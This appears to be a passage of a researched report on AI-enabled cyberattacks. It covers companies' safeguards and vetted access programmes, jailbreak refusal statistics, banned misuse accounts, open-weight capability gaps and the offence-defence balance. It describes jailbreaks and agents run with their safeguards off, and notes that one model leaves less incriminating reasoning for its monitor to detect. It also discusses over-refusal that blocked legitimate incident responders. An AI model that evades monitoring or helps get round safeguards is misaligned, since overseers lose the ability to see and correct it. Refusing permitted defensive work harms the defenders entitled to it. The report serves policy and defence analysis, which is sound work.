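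Some users even show AI companies documents that their targets would never have seen. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people who ran covert social media campaigns and asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which set out their goals and strategy.

But the host usually can't tell who owns the network at the other end. It may belong to the user, to a client who has paid for a test, or to a victim. GTG-1002 claimed to be a security firm running defensive tests, and a real security firm would have sent many of the same messages.

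### From refusals to identity checks

Developers first train their models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI now also trains its models on simulated agent tasks, so that they learn to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers.

Classifiers, which are programs that sort traffic into categories, check what the model receives and writes. For Astra, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which identifies what kind of help the user is getting and can block it. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors patterns of activity inside Astra as it writes. If these suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system holds back the text while a separate check determines whether to release it.

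Requests that look acceptable one at a time can add up to an attack, so companies also review an account's whole history. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques from MITRE's catalogue. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its harness linked the techniques into one largely automatic operation, which a reviewer could hardly see in a single request. When OpenAI judges an account risky, it can monitor the account more closely, make the model refuse more requests, or ban the user.

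Identity checks work in the other direction, by giving people who prove who they are access to help that the model would otherwise refuse.

These safeguards are all designed for cases where the user is the danger. OpenAI now also monitors Astra's public use in case the model itself exceeds its instructions, using the kind of monitoring it introduced internally after the Hugging Face intrusion. The monitor can pause a conversation, but OpenAI warns that a harmful action can happen first because the monitor runs alongside the agent. Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which leaves less evidence for the monitor to detect.

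### What a 91.5 percent refusal rate measures

The most widely quoted figure about these safeguards covers only the model's own refusals. In a test of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it should refuse, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later added two smaller models from the GPT-6 family:

| Model | Jailbreak prompts refused | 95% confidence interval |
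|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

Sol failed on 41 percent of the prompts, nearly five times Astra's 8.5 percent. The confidence intervals are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of prompts can explain some of it. OpenAI had other AI models write them, with instructions to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol faced attacks aimed at its own generation, while Astra mostly faced attacks aimed at its predecessors. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts from a model it hadn't used to produce training data. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how Astra would do against people who have spent months studying it.

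The test also leaves out the classifiers and account reviews, so a prompt that gets past Astra's training may still fail in the real product. In this respect, the figure makes the whole system look weaker than it is.

The test also does not measure how often Astra refuses legitimate work, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. OpenAI says some of Luna's high scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

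Finally, the 91.5 percent that Astra stops is a share of prompts, not of attackers, and an attacker can try again. Someone who sent ten such prompts, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, would get at least one harmful answer 59 percent of the time. However, one answer is rarely enough for an intrusion, and each failed attempt adds evidence for the account review.

Tests of the complete system are more informative. OpenAI tried previously reported jailbreaks on Astra with its safeguards running, and none led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench. Four private security firms, which could see where in the system their attempts failed, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that got Astra to help with exploits, and added protections against them. Its testers had an advantage over outsiders because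 they could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules. But they found several weaknesses shortly before release, so some probably remain.

### Accounts found and banned

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on misuse. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards or the company's investigators had found the accounts. About two-thirds of the users (560) had sought help writing malware. Only 54 (6.5 percent) had used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading through a network after breaking in, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

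Anthropic rated 33.5 percent of the accounts medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also conclude that more attackers are using AI. That may well be true, but these data can't establish it. The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned, chosen because it knew enough about them to classify their techniques.

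Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives case studies from December 2025 to August 2026. One suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took login tokens from more than 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

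Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case, but often the attackers had already stolen data. In one case, they used a victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key makes the attacker look like a legitimate customer, at least at first. Account review appears to work better for investigating attackers and limiting further harm than for preventing the first theft.

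All the cyber cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but attackers might also have had less access to these models or gone undetected.

Other companies' reports are harder to compare. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, but that total includes scams and propaganda as well as hacking. The two groups of accounts in OpenAI's June 2026 report ran influence campaigns and did not break into any systems. Google says it disables malicious Gemini accounts and also relies on classifiers and protections inside the model.

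The companies have also described the benefit to attackers differently. In October 2025, OpenAI said that attackers were using AI to work faster and had not gained new offensive abilities from its models. By September 2026, Anthropic described individuals running campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability, since a person who can do the work of a team with a model's help can attempt attacks that were previously out of reach, even if every technique is old.

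A ban also removes only one of an attacker's tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The operators Hunt.io discovered used both Claude Code and a DeepSeek model, so Anthropic could have seen only part of what they were doing. Misuse reports are therefore good evidence of what some attackers did with a particular model, but poor evidence of how many attackers there are or what share the companies catch.

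### How safeguards blocked Hugging Face's responders

Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 in July after leading commercial models' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained attack commands and exploit code from its attackers' log. Hugging Face says that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The agents that broke in had been running without their safeguards.

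Attack and defence look alike because they often require the same information. The hearing-aid company's analyst might paste the malformed request from the server's log into a chatbot and ask what it does. The attacker might have asked the same question the night before, while preparing the request. A company may need a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is dangerous, and an attacker needs one to use the flaw. The difference is whether the person has permission, which the text of their prompt can't prove.

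A model could prompt users to confirm that they have permission, but anyone can claim to have it. The attackers in Taiwan told their models that the work was authorised testing. A model that accepts such claims will help some attackers, but real defenders will be turned away if it ignores them.

CyberScoop had covered the launch of OpenAI's Daybreak programme in May, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* already listed malware analysis among the uses open to vetted defenders. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, was therefore not quite right to say, in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), that no leading AI company offered legitimate responders a verified way around this problem. But OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the programme only after the intrusion, and a scheme that requires an application is of little use to a company that first hears of it during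 an attack.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it. This also keeps stolen passwords and attack data inside the company, which would be useful even if hosted services allowed all of the defenders' requests. But Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and hardware to run a large model. A 400-person manufacturer would probably find it much harder to set one up over a weekend.

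### Daybreak's vetted access

Daybreak tries to solve the problem by checking the user, since the request alone often can't settle whether the work is legitimate. OpenAI now offers three levels of access:

| Access | Who can have it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Full safeguards, with help for tasks such as reviewing and fixing code |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals for defensive work on several models, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra |
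| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on more models, including both Astras, and access to models trained for cybersecurity |

Individuals who apply for Blue must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. The reduced refusals stay off until the user turns them on. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

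OpenAI has measured how much difference Blue makes to the share of requests that a model completes:

| Request | Sol, standard | Sol with Blue | Astra, standard | Astra with Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit to confirm a flaw | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Carry out simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Help with advanced attack techniques | 1.5% | 2.0% | – | 3.5% |

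With Blue, both models also completed every request to find, analyse and fix flaws. Blue barely changes the completion rate for the tasks in the bottom row, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login system, but Red raises it greatly. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Red, completed 95.0 percent of these requests. Its predecessor, whose refusals security researchers had complained about, completed 57.3 percent.

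The column for Astra with Blue shows a setup that OpenAI has tested but that Blue users cannot get today. They still get Astra with its standard safeguards, though OpenAI says it is working to change this. To confirm a flaw in their own software, they therefore have to use a weaker model, such as GPT-6 Sol, or apply for Red through an organisation.

Vetting helps because OpenAI can check a passport or a company's records much more reliably than it can infer a stranger's motives from code. OpenAI also knows whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. But a verified user can still lie about having permission to test a network, and someone else can steal a trusted account, so OpenAI continues to monitor Daybreak users. Guru and colleagues describe a similar programme at Anthropic that lets verified defenders continue work the company's safeguards might otherwise stop.

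Small companies may never apply for access to the models. They could still benefit indirectly, because approved security firms can use the models on clients' behalf without giving them direct access, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. OpenAI is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak*. Credits help with the cost of using a model, but a company without security staff would still need someone to act on the results.

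### Copies that nobody monitors

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because its developer had no control over how Hugging Face used it. Open-weight models are useful to attackers for the same reason. Once someone has downloaded one, its developer can't read the prompts, review the account or withdraw the copy. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people can then retrain it to comply.

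AI models without safeguards are easy to find. SecureWorld reports that the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose creators described them as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown sells security products, and the count doesn't measure how many of the models are any good at hacking or how many of the downloads were for that purpose.

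OpenAI says China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on the operators' own machines. The propaganda groups OpenAI caught in June had used ChatGPT anyway, and the company doesn't know why. If more operators follow the strategy, AI companies could report less misuse while the activity continues elsewhere.

### Strict refusals or broad access?

The case for strict refusals is strongest where a hosted model can do something that freely available models can't. If Astra built zero-day exploits for anyone who asked, a single user could cause enormous damage before the software's maker had a fix. Refusing doesn't stop attackers, but it helps by pushing them towards weaker models.

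Strict refusals also hinder people who have done nothing wrong. Before Astra's release, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to security. Refusals can slow careful defenders more than determined attackers, because attackers can switch to another model or break the rules, whereas a hospital's security team may have a contract with one provider and a policy against using unapproved software.

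Hugging Face had more reason than most to demand looser safeguards, but it said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures". That seems right, because a company can reasonably be permissive about log analysis and very strict about new exploits. Help with reading the log of a finished attack gives a new attacker rather little, and GLM-5.2 could already provide it, so blocking it greatly hinders defenders for a small gain in safety. Building a new exploit for a fully updated browser is much more dangerous, and most security teams never need to do it.

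Confirming whether a known flaw is exploitable falls between these cases, and vetting is most useful here. The argument for keeping Astra's help from most vetted defenders depends on how long its lead over open-weight models lasts. If AISI's estimate of four to seven months holds, strict refusals give defenders about that long to find and fix their flaws, but those without access to the best models will have to use weaker ones.

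## Which developers lead, and how fast do others catch up?

During 2026 the lead in cyber ability passed from Anthropic to OpenAI, while Chinese developers of open-weight models followed several months behind. Models can only be meaningfully compared on the same test, and their ranking can change from one test to another. In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.6 percent on CVE-Bench and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 66.7 percent, but on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent and Opus 4 scored 46.9 percent.

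### Anthropic and OpenAI

For just a few weeks, Mythos Preview was the only model to have finished The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. (AISI's later figure for GPT-5.5 is also three.) GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

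Anthropic was further ahead at writing exploits, with 18 complete ones on ExploitBench to GPT-5.5's one. The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki (2026). Mythos Preview reached its score on the index about seven months earlier than expected from the earlier trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 reached its score two to three months earlier (1 to 5 months). These intervals overlap, so the size of Anthropic's lead was quite uncertain.

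By the autumn, OpenAI had the strongest public evidence of a lead. Its two Astra models got through Zero Energy in every completed run, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed all twelve attempts. But Mythos 5 came out in June, almost three months before GPT-6 Astra, and is no longer Anthropic's most capable model. The evidence doesn't cover Anthropic's newest models.

### How to measure a gap in months

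AISI measures the gap between open-weight and leading closed models in months, because defenders can't tell from scores of 24 and 32 percent how long they have to prepare. It tests an open-weight model, finds the earliest leading closed model that did equally well on the same test, and counts the months between the two release dates.

For its July 2026 estimate, AISI used its cyber ranges and 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task. The short tasks go from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience in security.

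| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months comes from the two rows for GLM-5.2 and applies only to that model, the best open-weight one. The gap was four months on short tasks and seven months on long attacks. DeepSeek's model was further behind on the cyber range. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

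Other groups get similar estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The Lyptus Research study that found cyber time horizons doubling put the older GLM-5 behind by 5.7 months, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*.

When the leading models improve faster, the gap in ability can grow even if the gap in months stays the same. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, which is consistent with AISI's four-month gap because the leaders improved a great deal in those months.

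The method also doesn't account for price. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make more than forty with V4-Pro. Repeated attempts won't help with a step the model can't do at all, but the lower price makes it much cheaper to retry steps that the model only sometimes gets right.

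### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. A week later, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far below the leading American models.

On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 earned all its points for partial progress and never ran arbitrary code. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

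K3 was closer to the best American models on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

The two institutes did not convert this into months, but AISI's earlier results allow a rough estimate. K3's average was just above that of Opus 4.6, released in February, and well below that of Mythos Preview, released in April, so K3 was somewhere between three and five months behind the best closed models. The estimate can't be much more precise, because those models improve in jumps and K3's average fell between two of them.

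K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had to switch off the American models' safeguards to run the same tests. They ran only a few tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. By 8 December, it had an answer for network attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model is the first with open weights to reach that level.

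AISI used three ranges with stronger protections than The Last Ones. Both models worked in the same harness, with no internet access and up to 200 million tokens per attempt. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

| Range | Starting point and defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps) | Inside a small company network, with antivirus on every machine | Finished 3 of 10; average step 20 | Finished 2 of 10; average step 19 |
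| Doing Life Advanced (23 steps) | Outside, with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack; machines fully updated | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | No planted route | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

"Comparable" here means that AISI could not tell the two models apart, which is a weaker claim than saying they are equal. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and two in ten with a rate from about 3 to 56 percent. Twelve failures on Zero Energy are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 22 percent. Even so, both models are far behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded every time.

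Kimi refused nothing, although AISI ran it as Moonshot offers it to customers, and each successful run cost about $42. AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards, which an ordinary attacker can't do. In practice, Kimi may therefore be more useful to a criminal, even if Mythos 5 is a little more capable.

AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 24 October, about four and a half months after Mythos 5, or about five months if we count to November, when Moonshot published the weights. The gap could be longer, because it is measured from when a closed model *first* reached this level, and Mythos Preview had been in use at selected companies since April. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on these ranges, the gap is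 more than six months. All of these figures are consistent with AISI's conclusion, but they don't show that the gap is still closing.

The match may also not extend to writing exploits, which AISI did not test. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes an unusual part of Moonshot's launch announcement, where the company explains how it measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. The model might therefore move through badly protected networks well but struggle against hardened software. However, anyone with the weights can try to train the ability back in, and it is unknown how hard that would be.

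Maier also says that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, for which Moonshot used much more computing power. Moonshot therefore made this progress in about three months without building a new model from scratch.

AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. If they stay four to seven months behind, a model that anyone can download would reach GPT-6 Astra's level between January and April. This simple extrapolation assumes that open-weight developers will catch up with Astra's jump in capability as quickly as they did with the one in the spring.

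### Booz Allen's index

A second comparison comes from Booz Allen, an American consulting company that works for defence and security agencies. In September, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which covers nine American and nine Chinese models. The index averages two scores. One measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software, and the other measures how far it gets through an attack on a Windows company network, with and without a stolen password. Booz Allen scored the attacks from the network's logs, so exaggerated claims in a model's output could not raise its score.

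| Model | Developer | Finding flaws | Attacking the network | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | xAI | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 20 | 56 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (15th) | Anthropic | 0 | 27 | 13 |

Mythos's large lead agrees with the other evidence from before Astra, which Booz Allen did not test. The order of the lower-ranked models is less certain. In Booz Allen's test, GLM-5.2 beat Kimi K3 at attacking the network, but AISI and CAISI found K3 well ahead of GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones. The tests used different networks and harnesses, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

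Booz Allen's account of the flaw-finding test is also hard to follow. It says models of every kind scored near the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted, yet eight of the 18 models scored zero for finding flaws. It also says all nine frontier models scored zero on a real flaw, but then says Anthropic's frontier models identified it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out this second contradiction and suggests that the zero applies to the scoring and not to every attempt.

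Booz Allen (2026) expanded the index to 30 models on 28 October and now puts Claude Opus 5 first. American models hold nine of the top ten places. The exception is Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, in seventh, which people can run on their own computers. This model raised the best Chinese score for attacking the network from 47 to 70, against an American best of 86. The low positions of xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 are misleading because their scores partly measure the companies' safeguards. Both models refused to attack, and Booz Allen did not have the special access it needed.

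### Model or harness?

The September report's most important claim is that a harness, the software that supports a model, can matter as much as the model itself. Booz Allen had tested every model without a harness, letting the model type one command at a time. Booz Allen says that when it gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness, Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos.

The Next Web says this closed a 67-point gap between 15th place and first. That claim is too precise, because Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with its harness. The comparison is also uneven, since Mythos had no harness and might have improved with one too.

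The claim is still plausible. GPT-5.5 achieved its only complete exploit on ExploitBench in OpenAI's own harness, and the attackers in Taiwan got far with open-source models and publicly available agent software. AISI gave Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 the same harness, which is the right way to compare two models, but an attacker can build a better harness. In July AISI acknowledged that it had not tuned its set-up for open-weight models and had probably underestimated them slightly. If a good harness can make up for several months of model progress, an attacker with an open-weight model may be less than four months behind. Booz Allen suspects this but has not tested Chinese or open-weight models with optimised harnesses.

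Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. According to its press release, it launched the index together with Guile, a product for disrupting attacks by AI agents. The company says its methods cut attackers' success by more than 95 percent in its own tests, but nobody has independently confirmed that figure. Its commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt the advice based on the ranking than the ranking itself, which doesn't promote any particular product.

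### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

The gap may be short partly because followers use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

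*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed American official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The disagreement is more about how much distillation helped than about whether it happened.

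Cyber ability offers a partial test of whether a model was trained on answers copied from Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few exploits. A model trained on them could do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on exploits. K3 completed no exploits on ExploitBench, which is consistent with this.

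But a model that had copied nothing could show the same pattern. In May, seven of the eight publicly available models on that test had also completed none, so K3's zero two months later was ordinary for a model slightly behind the public frontier. K3.1 Pro's success on AISI's ranges doesn't settle the question either, because it could have come from Moonshot's own additional training, from distillation or from both.

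### What governments have made public

These comparisons rank companies' models and don't measure countries' ability to attack. Britain and the United States acknowledge conducting offensive cyber operations, through the National Cyber Force and US Cyber Command, but reveal little about how they use AI in them. China denies accusations of hacking, and nobody has publicly established who was behind the agents that attacked Taiwan's government.

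The country where a model was developed is a poor guide to who uses it. The Chinese group GTG-1002 used Claude, an American model, while the American company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which is Chinese, and any intelligence service can download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Much of what the British and American governments do publish is about testing and defence. AISI and CAISI release evaluations like the one of Kimi K3. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have warned that AI is making threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. A column in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities away from malicious users.

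American oversight focuses on the leading developers. The White House has a voluntary scheme to review certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but the scheme reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A model like K3.1 Pro would fall outside it.

Booz Allen, a contractor with government clients, makes the most explicit public call in this debate for offensive use. It urges the United States to develop agents for authorised attacks as well as for defence, and to aim for "cyber overmatch", meaning clear superiority in both. Its recommendation isn't evidence of what the US government is doing.

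### Is it a race?

A chart of rising scores can't show that developers are in the race people often describe, where each speeds up or takes more risks because of what its rivals do. Companies that ignored one another but used similar methods would produce much the same chart.

Different developers' models seem to be improving at hacking in parallel. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* finds that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol both jumped well above the earlier trend in writing exploits. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's skill came from general progress in coding and reasoning, any developer that improves its coding models will probably also make them better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to.

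Release dates are slightly better evidence that companies react to their rivals. Tauschek and Wong (2026) report in *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* that, in the week of 31 August, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and a restricted Mythos 5.1, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash with a version for cybersecurity. A company can bring a launch forward by a few days to answer a rival, but it can't create the model's abilities in that time, so the shared week tells us little about why the models improved. All three companies also tightened their controls on advanced cyber use in those releases, which suggests they didn't care only about getting ahead.

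Some developers have slowed their work or limited their models' abilities. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release after it could no longer rule out a "Critical" rating, and Moonshot says it weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits. A developer that thought only of its rivals would have had little reason to make either decision, though neither proves that competition was weak.

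If the American accusations are right, distillation would be the clearest case of one developer's progress depending on another's. A company that learns from the leader's answers is following, and it might slow down if the leader did. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, tighter access to American models could lengthen the gap of four to seven months. If it comes mostly from the developers' own training, tighter access would hardly change the gap, and defenders would have to plan for Astra's abilities to become freely available next year.

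## Does AI favour the attacker or the defender?

GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy cost a median of $168 each, but we can't tell whether that favours the attacker without knowing what it would cost to stop one. The *offence-defence balance* is what an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what a defender must spend to stop the attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the idea to military studies. A new technology can make both sides much stronger without changing the balance, so evidence that models are good at hacking doesn't show which side gains.

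### What happens when both sides spend more

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes as both attackers and defenders invest more. In its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, growing investment helps the attacker while spending is low and helps the defender once spending is high enough.

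Better tools for finding flaws can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on how many flaws the defender fixes in time. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side independently has the same chance, *x*, of finding any one of them. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender has not fixed. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker can use a given flaw with probability *x*(1 − *x*), which rises until *x* is one half and then falls. If the defender fixes only half of what it finds in time, the probability is *x*(1 − *x*/2), which keeps rising as *x* approaches 1.

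| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker gets in if the defender fixes every flaw it finds | Attacker gets in if the defender fixes half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | Over 99% |

When neither side searches much, the attacker usually has no flaws to exploit. As both sides search more, the attacker at first finds more flaws that the defender has missed, but few such flaws are left once both sides find nearly everything. The defender benefits from this only if it also fixes the flaws it finds. In the right-hand column, better searching never helps the defender.

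The calculation leaves out the flaws that new code keeps adding. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side searches first.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI might change each, in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). CSET's policy brief based on this work, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives no single answer. It finds that AI will help both sides in many ways and that defenders can take steps to improve their odds.

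The answer may also depend on the target. A column in Lawfare argues that AI makes the least difference when states attack large, well-funded organisations, partly because these organisations have more data to train their defensive models on. But its evidence ends in early 2025, long before Astra's exploits against hardened products made strong targets look less safe.

### The case for each side

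The argument that AI favours attackers has four main premises:

1. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect everything.
2. An attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked, which suits an AI agent working by trial and error.
3. A failed attack costs the attacker little, but a mistaken defensive action can shut down the defender's own business.
4. A fix protects nobody until users install it, and publishing it helps attackers work out what the flaw was.

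*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that attackers have an advantage because defenders must protect everything, and that frontier AI may now add to it. One reason it gives is that the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run. An attacker can often afford to use them on a single target, but a defender has to pay to search everything it owns.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, that an exploit either works or doesn't, while defensive work often has no clear sign of success. Defenders also have to act on systems that people are using. A patch might take down the server that lets staff work from home, which could look much like an attack to the company's board. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action, so defenders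 can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

The defenders' case rests on their control of the software:

1. The maker has the source code and can search it before releasing the product.
2. One fix can protect every user.
3. A fixed flaw is no longer useful against anyone who has installed the fix.
4. The maker can redesign the software so that a whole class of flaw becomes impossible.

These premises are mostly about the companies that make software, while Chismon's are about the organisations that run it, so both cases could be right. The kill-chain argument also weakens the first premise of the case that AI favours attackers, but only once an intruder is inside and if somebody is watching.

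### Flaws found and fixed through Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing tests whether defenders can benefit from searching for vulnerabilities first. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 to give defenders access to Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

After about a month, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

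Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how far those findings had got by 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 |
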